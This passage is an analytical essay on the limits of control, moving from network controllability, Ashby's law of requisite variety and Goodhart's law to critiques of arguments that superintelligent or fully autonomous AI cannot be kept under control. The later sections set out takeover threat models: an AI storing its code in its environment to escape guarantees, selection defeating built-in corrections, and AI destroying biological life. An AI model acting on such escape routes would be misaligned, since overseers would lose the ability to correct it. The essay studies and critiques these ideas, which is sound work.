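The long routes already mentioned are part of the trouble. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the driver wants it to be one metre further back, still travelling forwards at 50 km/h. The driver has to stop, reverse a long way and accelerate again, and the manoeuvre is hardly shorter if the target is only a centimetre back. In a network, every node the controller doesn't drive directly can force a detour like this. When Sun and Motter drove 15 of a network's 100 nodes, the average route to a target a hundredth of a unit away was about 100,000 units long.

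Chen and colleagues found that networks that need the fewest driver nodes in theory can be the hardest to control in practice, because each driver has to act through a longer chain of nodes. In random networks of 100 nodes with an average of six or eight links each, the chance that a computed control would work was close to zero for the networks that in theory needed the fewest drivers.

These results apply to plans calculated in advance and carried out without feedback. Drivers parking a car can see where it is going and correct it, so they don't work out the pedal movements to 16 digits. Such feedback can make up for a lot of imprecision, as it does in the logistic map. But it can't reduce the energy below the minimum, which applies to every way of reaching the target on time. Feedback is also sometimes unavailable. In *Networkcontrology*, Motter gives the examples of switching genes off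 to alter a cell and stopping a failure that is already cascading through a network.

A controller can use less energy by driving more nodes, and Chen and colleagues found that a few extra inputs in well-chosen places reduce the energy sharply. It can also use less by setting the states of fewer nodes, called targets. In a three-node example from *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016), setting all three nodes takes 382 units of energy and setting just one takes 66. In the paper's larger networks, the worst-case energy fell exponentially as the share of targeted nodes shrank.

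### Aiming for less than every state

Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, objected to the finding that a controller must drive about 80 per cent of the nodes in gene networks. They pointed out that laboratories had already turned one type of cell into another by acting on five or fewer genes out of about 30,000. Liu and colleagues replied that this only moves the cell from one stable state to another, which is not full control. They also conceded that their maps of gene networks were very incomplete, and estimated that with ten times as many links, the share of nodes a controller must drive would fall to about 11 per cent.

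Both sides have a point, but the more useful one for premise 1 is that people who want to change a cell seldom need to be able to put it into any state they choose. Motter recommends aiming for a basin of attraction, the set of states from which a system settles into a particular pattern by itself. Moving a marble from one bowl to another, for example, only requires getting it over the rim.

His method uses a model to forecast where the system is heading and find the moment when it will pass closest to the desired pattern. The method then calculates a small, permissible change to the present state that would bring the system closer still, and repeats this until the system falls into the basin. Doubling the number of variables makes the calculation less than six times as long, so it remains practical for large networks. In some models of food webs, suppressing species that would otherwise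 die out later could prevent a whole cascade of extinctions. The method needs a good model of the network, but a version of it works with moderate noise.

Real networks are also nonlinear, and advice from the linear theory can be badly wrong for them. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, used field data to model communities of plants and pollinators. They started each community in a collapsed state, kept one pollinator species at a fixed abundance, and recorded how much they had to strengthen the benefits species gave one another before the community recovered. Species with many links were usually the best to support, while the linear theory favoured species with few. The two rankings disagreed in most of the 43 communities. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because reviving a community is easier than being able to bring it to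 any state, but it is a reason for caution about using a list of driver nodes to decide which species to protect.

Networks of chaotic parts can also be controlled, at least in simulation. In *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks*, Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2026) steered networks of chaotic oscillators onto a repeating orbit. The links between oscillators spread the effect to those that received no direct input, although stronger links didn't always help. The team halved the number of measuring points by measuring one oscillator in each pair and using the result to steer both, but this worked under a narrower range of conditions. They also knew every oscillator's equations in advance, which is seldom true outside a simulation.

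None of this work identifies a number of parts beyond which control becomes impossible. As complexity increases, control takes more knowledge of the network, more precision and more effort. If these requirements grow exponentially, they will eventually exceed what any real controller can meet, so a defender of premise 1 can fairly say that nobody will ever set every gene in a cell to a chosen level through a handful of inputs. But that combines the most demanding target with the fewest inputs, and a biologist who wants to turn a connective-tissue cell into a neuron doesn't need that much control. To show that control is impossible, and not just very difficult, the argument has to rely on outside disturbances and rules that change in response to the controller, which most of these models leave out.

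## Openness: disturbances the controller did not choose

Premise 2 is that nobody can prepare a response to each of those outside disturbances, because nobody has listed them all. Ashby's result on how many responses a controller needs is the closest thing premise 2 has to a mathematical foundation.

### How many responses a controller needs

Suppose eight different gusts can push a boat off course. The helmsman sees each gust coming, but the rudder has only two positions, which move the boat four metres left or four metres right. The table shows where the boat ends up, with the helmsman's better choice in bold.

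| The gust pushes the boat | Rudder left | Rudder right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m left | 11 m left | **3 m left** |
| 5 m left | 9 m left | **1 m left** |
| 3 m left | 7 m left | **1 m right** |
| 1 m left | 5 m left | **3 m right** |
| 1 m right | **3 m left** | 5 m right |
| 3 m right | **1 m left** | 7 m right |
| 5 m right | **1 m right** | 9 m right |
| 7 m right | **3 m right** | 11 m right |

The boat ends up in one of four places, and no rule for using the rudder can reduce that to three. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so with two columns, at most two gusts can lead to the same outcome. Eight gusts therefore lead to at least four outcomes. In general, $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses produce at least $r/c$ outcomes.

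Ashby usually measured variety in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It takes three such answers to pick out one gust from eight, so the gusts have 3 bits of variety, and the two rudder positions have 1 bit. On this scale the division becomes a subtraction:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

This is the law of requisite variety, where $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ that of the responses and $V_O$ that of the outcomes. For the boat, 3 bits minus 1 bit leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. The helmsman would need eight rudder positions to bring the boat to the same place every time. Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". No invention can remove this limit, because it follows mathematically from the table of disturbances and responses.

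However, the law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the controller always does the same thing, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Many real systems don't work this way. If a canal's banks stop the boat one metre either side of its course, the helmsman can steer left every time and there are still only two outcomes. Ashby also covered cases where an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes from $r/c$ to $r/(kc)$.

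Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. It says that a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

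Ashby applied the law to very large systems and concluded that they are hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, not because of size itself. That variety tends to grow with size, because each part that is open to the world lets in more. If he is right, premise 2 matters more than premise 1. He also concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This is doubtful, and Ashby himself left the claim to be tested later. A single order, such as a curfew, produces the same outcome in millions of households that would otherwise have spent the evening differently, so the table for a dictator has many repeated outcomes.

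### Ways to shrink the problem

Premise 2 relies on the unlimited number of things that might disturb a system. But the law applies only to differences that affect the outcome, and people can reduce those in several ways.

One way to handle disturbances is to buffer or filter them. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell reduces all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing, with a fencer, who wears no armour and must watch his opponent closely to parry. The shell works without information about what is coming. Lloyd, in *Learning How to Control Complex Systems*, gives the example of a nineteenth-century farmer who planted some corn in case his wheat failed. A modern farmer instead buys options that guarantee an income. Neither has to know whether the threat to the wheat is hail or locusts.

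The controller can also reduce the disturbances that reach the system. A bacterial culture in a closed incubator with filtered air is exposed to far fewer disturbances than the same culture on a windowsill. Or the controller can accept a wider range of outcomes. The helmsman with two rudder positions can't hold the boat to one line, but if the channel has three metres of clear water on each side, he never runs aground. Ashby called lowering one's standards "somewhat trivial" as a solution, but most practical control works this way, and the section on bounding is about doing it deliberately.

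Ashby was most interested in finding constraints, which are patterns that make the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it looks. Suppose only three things can disturb a heated water bath: a draught, a patch of sunlight, or a cold object placed in it. If 400 of these disturbances occur in a year, there are $3^{400}$ possible sequences, far more than anyone could list, but having the right response to each of the three disturbances is enough to handle every sequence. So running for a long time doesn't by itself require more responses. The bath's temperature control has trouble only when a disturbance is of a new kind or too big for the heater.

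These remedies have drawbacks. Lloyd points out that options traders who borrow heavily fail spectacularly when their hedges go wrong, and that engines with microprocessors are reliable but hard to repair. Narrowing the opening also has a limit when a system exists to exchange things with its surroundings. A port could prevent smuggling by admitting no ships, but it would then no longer handle any trade.

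### How much a controller has to know

The helmsman needs to know which gust is coming as well as having enough rudder positions. The law of requisite variety counts all gusts equally, but some may be much rarer than others. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, takes this into account. If the possible states of a system have probabilities $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

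Eight equally likely gusts have an entropy of 3 bits. If one gust occurs 93 per cent of the time and the other seven 1 per cent each, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits. A long list of possible disturbances can therefore involve little uncertainty if most of them are rare. This helps when the goal is good average performance, but not when the controller must guarantee a result, because any of the rare gusts could break the guarantee.

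Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much observation can help. Let $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ be the most entropy that a controller can remove from a system without observing it, and let $I$ be the number of bits that it learns about the system's state by observing. Then the amount it can remove with observation satisfies

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I$$

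Each bit the controller observes lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and flipping blindly does not reduce it. A controller that observes the state first gains 1 bit of information, flips the system if necessary, and always produces the desired state.

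The first term on the right also matters. A controller with a button that set the system to 0 from any state would not need to observe the system first. Such an action takes many states to one. For example, a laboratory technician can sterilise a culture with steam without counting the bacteria. This kind of action is powerful, but its outcome is fixed.

Control also requires more than lowering entropy, since a heater stuck at full power may hold a room steadily at the wrong temperature. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove that control is perfect only if the final state is statistically independent of every source of noise. Ashby had the same idea about air conditioning. If it works well, nobody can tell the weather from an indoor thermometer.

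The bound covers a single action. When errors grow by themselves, the controller has to keep learning about them, and the data-rate theorem gives the rate required. *Control Capacity* (2017) states that if an error multiplies by $a$ at each step, the controller can keep it within limits only if it receives more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step. An error that doubles at each step therefore requires more than one bit of feedback per step. Doubling an error written in binary moves every digit up one place, so at each step another digit becomes large enough to matter. The controller has to know that digit to cancel it.

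The calculation is short. Suppose the controller knows that the boat is within $C$ metres of its course, and a lookout tells it only "left" or "right", which is one bit. It aims for the middle of that half, which leaves an uncertainty of $C/2$. This grows to $aC/2$ by the next step, and a fresh gust adds up to $B$ metres:

$$C_{\text{next}} = \frac{a}{2}\,C + B$$

The uncertainty settles at $4B$ if $a$ is 1.5 and at $20B$ if $a$ is 1.9. If $a$ is exactly 2, it grows by $B$ at every step. Adding a third message, "middle", when $a$ is 2 shrinks the uncertainty to two thirds of its previous size before the next gust, so it settles at $3B$. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest sufficient number of messages is one more than the whole-number part of $a$.

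These are small amounts of information. In the chaotic population from the previous section, a deviation near the fixed point grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. One bit a year, "too many" or "too few", is therefore enough to hold the population near that point if the disturbances are tiny. A system with several unstable directions needs more information because each direction adds to the total, as *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows for noisy channels. Parts whose errors die away by themselves add nothing, however many there are.

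### Disturbances that nobody foresaw

The helmsman in the table sees the gust coming, but a thermostat responds to an open window only when the room starts to cool. Ashby showed that a controller which gets all its information from the error can never be perfect, because if it held the temperature exactly constant, there would be no error to give it information. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in a stream of ice-cold air, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already signalled the cold.

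Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", but it doesn't require anyone to list the disturbances. As the first section noted, a thermostat needn't know why a room is cooling. It allows small temperature errors and uses them to prevent large ones. So the inference in premise 2, from "nobody has listed the disturbances" to "nobody can respond to them", fails for any disturbance whose effects the controller can detect and reverse in time.

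Disturbances are harder to handle when their size has no limit. If gusts have no maximum strength, one will eventually carry the boat outside any range that the lookout's messages cover. Kostina and colleagues' controller therefore checks now and then whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops steering and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the boat, then returns to normal operation. Even with a single bit per step, this is mathematically guaranteed to keep the average size of the error bounded for ever, provided the error less than doubles at each step and extreme gusts are rare enough. No controller could guarantee that the error itself will always stay below some fixed value, because a strong enough gust can always exceed it.

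Their controller can push with unlimited strength, however, and real ones can't. If the strongest available push is $M$, an error larger than $M/(a-1)$ grows faster than the controller can reduce it. For an error that grows by half at each step ($a = 1.5$), that threshold is $2M$. If gusts have no maximum strength, one will eventually take the boat past the threshold, and only a chance gust in the other direction can bring it back. Premise 2 is right in this case, where the system is unstable, the controller's strength is limited, and the disturbances have no limit. A stable system can recover once the disturbance subsides. A cold snap may overwhelm a heater for a week, but the room warms up again when the cold snap ends.

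### Whether a controller needs a model

Premise 2 would be much stronger if a controller had to contain a model of everything that might disturb the system, since nobody can model all of an open system's surroundings. Conant and Ashby's title seems to make a similar claim, and their result is widely known as the good regulator theorem.

They proved something more modest, that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If an optimal regulator gave different responses to the same state, with different outcomes, then shifting some probability towards the more likely outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. Any responses that it mixes must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

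That leaves a rule that assigns a response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model. The theorem allows the response to be the same for every state, so if the best policy is to hold a door shut whatever the wind does, a doorstop counts as a model of the wind. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that controllers need one. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth's suggestion that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics.

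The word "every" in the title is wrong too. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* so that it covers every good regulator. They count a regulator as good if, from some set of starting states, it keeps the system within acceptable limits indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but these beliefs depend partly on how the observer describes the regulator, and they may be trivial.

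So the theorem does not support the *Limits to Control* programme's claim that a controller must model and simulate an AI's effects to correct them. A model often helps, especially when a controller has to act before an error appears. Whether a particular system needs one depends on how much time there is between the first sign of an error and the point when it can no longer be corrected.

### Failure over a long time

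Even a controller that copes with almost everything will occasionally meet something that it can't handle. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 each day, and the days are independent. A century has about 36,525 days, so the chance of getting through it without a failure is

$$0.9999^{36525} \approx 0.026$$

or about 2.6 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting the century, the controller would need a daily failure chance of about 1 in 3.6 million. A falling risk, as noted earlier, may never add up to certain failure, but it has to fall fast enough.

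| Chance of failure | No failure in 100 years | In a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 every day | 2.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% in year 1, ½% in year 2, ⅓% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% in year 1, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last column depends on whether the yearly chances of failure add up to a finite total, as they do in the bottom row. In the middle row the total grows without limit, so failure is certain eventually, but the growth is so slow that a million years will probably pass without a failure.

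Openness makes it hard to keep the risk falling. Experience and better design can reduce failures that start inside a system, but they don't make earthquakes rarer. Backups help a great deal when they fail independently. If two independent controllers each fail on one day in 10,000 and are repaired overnight, both fail on the same day only once in 100 million days on average. The chance of a century without a double failure is then 99.96 per cent. But an earthquake may destroy both at once. For the risk to halve every year, somebody has to keep adding protection that the same outside event won't destroy. No theorem rules this out, but nobody has a method for doing it indefinitely.

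### The perpetual motion comparison

Yampolskiy has compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises, sets out his argument in detail. He says permanent safety is equivalent to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the AI keeps learning, changing itself, and interacting with its surroundings and with malevolent people. He adds that an existential failure allows no second chance.

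The comparison is poor because conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work without a supply of energy, even for one turn, but no known law rules out a single day of safety or sets a minimum daily risk. A wheel that slowly loses energy to friction is a closer match, with each turn's loss standing for a year's risk. But the wheel can keep turning if somebody changes its bearings and connects it to a motor that replaces the lost energy. Touchette and Lloyd's results likewise allow a controller to keep removing disorder from a system as long as it has enough information and can shed the disorder somewhere else. An open system can receive repairs and information as well as disturbances, so the comparison fits only a safety system that people build once and then leave alone.

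Yampolskiy's other premises don't depend on the comparison. The demand for zero bugs is too strict, since a bug is catastrophic only if something triggers it and nothing else stops the harm. The point about second chances is stronger, because people would have to reduce the risk by learning from near misses alone. *On Controllability of AI* also warns that the worst case people plan for may leave out "unknown unknowns". This repeats premise 2 and is a good reason to doubt any precise estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk can't fall. Yampolskiy borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". He says he wants the first, but the perpetual motion comparison supplies only the second.

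One of his premises concerns influence that passes from the system to its environment, which the examples of the gusts and the thermostat leave out. He argues that an AI that modifies itself could store parts of its code in its environment, so a guarantee about the code inside would no longer cover the whole system. Restricting exchange with the environment, as with the incubator, works well against draughts and stray microbes, which don't look for another way through, but it may not work against a system that changes in response to the barrier.

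## Adaptation: systems that respond to being controlled

Premise 3 is that a system may change in response to control, so a method can stop working because people used it. For example, if a port searches every container on one quay, smugglers have a reason to use another quay. How much trouble this causes depends on how the system changes.

### Reacting, learning and evolving

A system that only reacts, like a heated room, keeps the same rules, so it is not adaptive in the strict sense. A system learns when experience changes the rules an individual follows. For example, a driver fined by a speed camera may slow down for that camera from then on and speed up after passing it.

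A population evolves when its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave different numbers of descendants. No individual has to change. Suppose that ten bacteria in a billion resist an antibiotic, and that a dose kills all but one in a million of the rest. The ten survive along with about 1,000 susceptible cells, so the resistant share rises from one in 100 million to about one in a hundred. A second dose probably leaves only the ten, and once they multiply, the drug no longer works on the population.

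People can also respond to a control before it takes effect, whereas bacteria can't anticipate a drug. Smugglers, for example, may move as soon as they hear about the searches. But authorities can bargain with people or fine them, which they can't do with bacteria.

### When people adjust to a policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that records of past behaviour are a poor guide to what a new policy will do, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy. This is the Lucas critique. The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

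$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. For years inflation wanders unpredictably around 2 per cent, so people expect 2 per cent. The records then show a reliable pattern, in which each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment.

A government that trusts this pattern raises inflation to 6 per cent, and unemployment falls to 3 per cent. But workers and firms come to expect 6 per cent inflation and build it into their wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, while inflation stays at 6. The equation held throughout, but the pattern in the records failed because it depended on expectations that the policy changed.

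Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that don't change when policy does, such as people's preferences and the available technology. He didn't conclude that policy is useless. Expectations can also help a controller. If people believe that a central bank will bring inflation back to 2 per cent, they set wages and prices accordingly, which makes the bank's job easier.

Goodhart's law is closely related. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when governments were trying to control the money supply, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. A common version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

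Suppose teachers have ten hours a week with a class. An hour of ordinary teaching adds one point to what the pupils know and one point to their test score. An hour of drilling for the test adds two points to the score and nothing to their knowledge. When nobody rewards high scores, the teachers spend all ten hours on ordinary teaching, and the score measures learning exactly. Once their pay depends on the score, they spend all ten hours drilling, which doubles the score but teaches the pupils nothing. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* describes several well-known problems in AI as applications of this principle, Goodhart's law, including "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

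The damage depends on how easily people can hit the target without doing what it was meant to encourage. If drilling added only half a point an hour, the teachers would go on teaching rather than drilling. Sometimes the adjustment is the purpose of the policy. A petrol tax still works after drivers adjust to it, because they adjust by using less petrol.

### Bacteria on a giant plate

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filmed bacteria evolving resistance to very high doses of antibiotic in less than two weeks. They filled a 120 by 60 centimetre dish with bands of black jelly. The outer bands contained no drug, the next ones in contained a modest dose, and each further band contained ten times as much as the one before. A layer of softer jelly on top let the bacteria swim.

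| Drug | Dose in each band, as a multiple of what stops ordinary *E. coli* | Time to overrun the highest dose | Rise in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days | 10,000-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days | 100,000-fold |

The team put *E. coli* in the drug-free bands. The bacteria ate the nutrients there and spread until they reached a dose that stopped their growth. Eventually a mutant that could grow in the next band appeared along that border, and its descendants spread across that band. The same thing happened at each border.

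The bacteria became resistant in many ways. In the trimethoprim experiments, the gene for the enzyme that the drug attacks mutated most often, but genes outside that enzyme's chemical pathway also mutated. Biologists had not usually associated three of the genes with resistance, so a list of known ways to become resistant would have been incomplete. Many resistant mutants grew poorly until further mutations restored their growth.

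But when Baym and colleagues put the drug-free band right next to the highest dose, the bacteria never got across with either drug. Some partly resistant mutants arose where the drug had seeped over the border, but their descendants spread no further. An intermediate dose between the two bands let the bacteria cross, unless that dose was itself too high. Partly resistant bacteria need somewhere to multiply before a more resistant mutant is likely to appear among them.

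The most resistant bacteria didn't always lead the advance. Some arose behind the front, where their relatives blocked their way. When the team moved a few of these ahead of the front, they grew where the bacteria at the front could not. Selection had favoured mutants that were resistant enough to advance and arose in the right place, over more resistant ones trapped behind them.

Baym and colleagues did not intend the plate to simulate a patient, but it shows that the same drug can fail or succeed depending on whether the bacteria are exposed to it in steps of increasing concentration. This counts against reading premise 3 as a rule that every method of control eventually defeats itself.

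### Two drugs at once

A controller can also require the population to make two unlikely changes at the same time. Suppose an infection contains a billion cells, and that one cell in 100 million resists drug A and one in 100 million resists drug B. Either drug alone meets about ten resistant cells:

$$10^9 \times 10^{-8} = 10$$

If resistance to one drug has no bearing on resistance to the other, the probabilities multiply, and the expected number of cells that resist both is

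$$10^9 \times 10^{-8} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-7}$$

or 0.0000001. Only about one such infection in ten million would contain even a single cell that resists both drugs.

The patient has to take the drugs together. If the doctor gives drug A first, the ten cells that resist it may grow back into a billion. About ten of those will also resist drug B, which then fails as well.

The advantage shrinks as resistance becomes more common. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (2024) models infections of ten billion cells and uses three very different mutation probabilities. If these are taken as the share of cells that resist each drug, and resistance to the two is independent, the expected numbers are:

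| Share of cells resistant to each drug | Cells resistant to drug A | Cells resistant to both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.000000000001 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

This estimate assumes that resistance to one drug is independent of resistance to the other, which can be wrong in several ways. For example, a single mutation may protect against both drugs. If one cell in ten billion in the original infection carries such a mutation, the expected number of cells resistant to both is 0.1, a million times the earlier figure. Treatment can still succeed if there are only a few such cells. In the simulated tumours of *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (2013), they sometimes died out by chance. With about 100 of them at the start, the tumour shrank and then grew back.

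Some bacteria also mutate unusually often, which makes a cell more likely to become resistant to both drugs. If every cell in the infection mutated 100 times as often, the expected number resistant to both would rise 10,000-fold. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* (2023) tested the effect of such cells by doubling the doses of two antibiotics every day for six days. When cells with a high mutation rate were present, resistance to both drugs emerged even in populations that received only one. These cells were more likely to become resistant to that drug, so they spread, and their frequent mutations then produced resistance to the other. But only treatment with both drugs helped the double resistance spread further.

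Bacteria can also acquire a piece of DNA that carries resistance to several drugs. Some parts of the body may receive only one of the two drugs, so cells there need to resist only that drug to survive.

These are reasons to choose the drugs carefully, but adaptation can still be overcome. The smallpox virus mutated too, but vaccinators eradicated it before any strain that could escape the vaccine took over. When trying to cure a tumour would mostly favour resistant cells, doctors may manage it instead.

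### The selection argument about AI

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, applies premise 3 in its strongest form to AI, arguing that selection would eventually defeat any correction people built into a fully autonomous AI. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) defines this as an AI that keeps learning and sustains itself without help from humans or other organic life. It would have to run its own mines, chip factories and power stations. Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build one in the next few years.

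Petillo, who summarises the argument without endorsing it, sets it out in nine steps:

1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even it can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its parts will eventually act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
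4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the others.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
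9. Therefore the AI will eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Ellen supports steps 2 to 4 by describing the AI as a population. Hardware wears out, so the AI has to keep making new parts. These parts vary, and so does the code stored in them. Some variants will be more likely than others to be maintained and copied. Ellen says that denying evolution would occur requires assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has even a slight advantage.

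That is a fair argument that some selection would take place, but it doesn't show that any particular variant would take over. Ellen quotes a calculation by Yudkowsky in which a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. Ellen objects that no variant has a fixed advantage, since its effects depend on its surroundings and on the other code it works with. This is true, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

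Ellen also expects this evolution to be fast, because code can spread across existing hardware in milliseconds and the AI would produce new code by learning as well as through random copying errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives this view some support. In its model, adaptation is slowest when it relies on natural selection alone. If learning is effective enough, adaptation speeds up when descendants inherit what their predecessors learned, and speeds up again when the system generates and chooses its own variants.

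For step 5, Ellen argues that a controller misses something at every stage, from detecting an effect to correcting it, but selection acts on any physical effect that helps a component persist, even one the controller hasn't detected. The controller would also have to continue learning to keep up, so it would become a fully autonomous AI itself, or merge with one, and need its own controller. Ellen also argues that safeguards that hold back the machinery's reproduction would tend to disappear, much as selection would remove an immune system that killed healthy gut bacteria.

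In step 7, the uncorrected effects are deadly because most conditions that suit the machines would kill humans. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 5, as several commenters on Petillo's post pointed out. Step 1 is that control is incomplete, but incomplete control may still be enough. Petillo doesn't prove step 5 but offers an intuition for it. The pressure of a gas is predictable, as Ashby noted, but the motion of three bodies orbiting one another soon departs from any forecast. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the effects of its actions.

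But engineers do control motion of this kind. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit shaped by the gravity of the Sun and Earth, and it stays there because its operators correct its course every few weeks. The operators need to forecast only as far as the next correction, as with the chaotic population in the section on complexity.

Ellen's comparison between control and selection is also weak because it sets the few effects a controller can track against all the effects selection could act on, when selection can act only on variants that have arisen. In the two-drug example, a controller made the dangerous variants extremely rare without tracking any cells. To establish step 5, Ellen and Landry would have to show that dangerous variants must arise and spread faster than any controller could remove them.

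### Objections and replies

Ellen set up a project to write a complete formal version of the argument when none was available. The proposal, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), acknowledges that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. It says Landry had formalised the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and precise analytical language that other researchers couldn't readily check. The project planned to work with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a simpler model, in which mathematical functions represent the AI and its controller. "Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function mixes up the information it receives. The question is whether any controller can keep the outputs of a sufficiently complex and hashy function within a desired set.

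Even a successful proof would have covered only part of the argument, because the proposal deferred the claim that the AI's effects would converge on human extinction.

Ellen replies that impossibility results often take a long time to explain and gain acceptance. Gödel needed an unfamiliar formal language, and computer scientists argued for years about a theorem on the limits of distributed databases. This is a good reason not to dismiss the argument just because it is unfamiliar. But Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check, and step 5 remains a conjecture until Ellen and Landry do the same.

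Another objection is that computers copy information far more accurately than cells do. A commenter under Ellen's 2025 post notes that software is already copied perfectly in enormous quantities, so stray bit flips won't make it evolve. Redundancy can make such errors extremely rare. Suppose a machine stores three copies of a bit, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks, and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If the flips are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a billion billion checks. This is the same calculation as in the two-drug example and also relies on independence, but this time it favours the controller.

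Ellen accepts that a stored copy is enough to correct a flipped bit. The reply is that a system that keeps learning is supposed to change, so an old copy can't be used to check code it has just learned. Harmful behaviour may also stay hidden in a neural network until a particular input triggers it. Even unchanged code can have new effects when its surroundings change.

Another commenter proposes keeping the AI's core fixed, with many identical copies, and letting it direct separate systems that learn. Ellen's definition makes this proposal needlessly hard to assess, because an AI that stops learning no longer counts as fully autonomous. If a designer can build a useful AI whose goals stay fixed while its knowledge grows, whether that AI meets the definition matters little. Ellen and Landry need to show that no such design could work, but the point about new surroundings shows only that it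 might fail.

Under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a commenter argues that small errors don't have to build up, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and a more intelligent system could devote more resources to backups. One reply is that a door panel came off a Boeing aircraft in flight in 2024 despite the manufacturer's and regulator's procedures. But that aircraft landed safely, and the FAA grounded similar ones until airlines had inspected them. The episode shows that control procedures fail, but also that people can stop one failure from leading to the next. A better reply is that backups work well in aviation because the software isn't constantly changing.

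It is also unclear how fast selection would work. One commenter accepts that it might eventually prevail but doubts that its effects would be measurable before the Sun dies. Ellen puts human extinction at most hundreds of years after a fully autonomous AI appears, but hasn't calculated a rate. To support this estimate, Ellen extends a thousand-year trend in energy use and finds that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. That trend concerns technology in general and would have the same result without AI, so it isn't evidence about the speed of selection. The extrapolation also assumes that energy use would keep growing exponentially while the planet became uninhabitable.

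A commenter on Ellen's *Designing for perpetual control* objects that human society also learns constantly and has to control itself, so the same logic would apply to people. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world and have learned some restraint from local collapses, whereas self-sufficient machines would have no such reason to hold back. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it Petillo concedes that dependence can counteract selection for growth.

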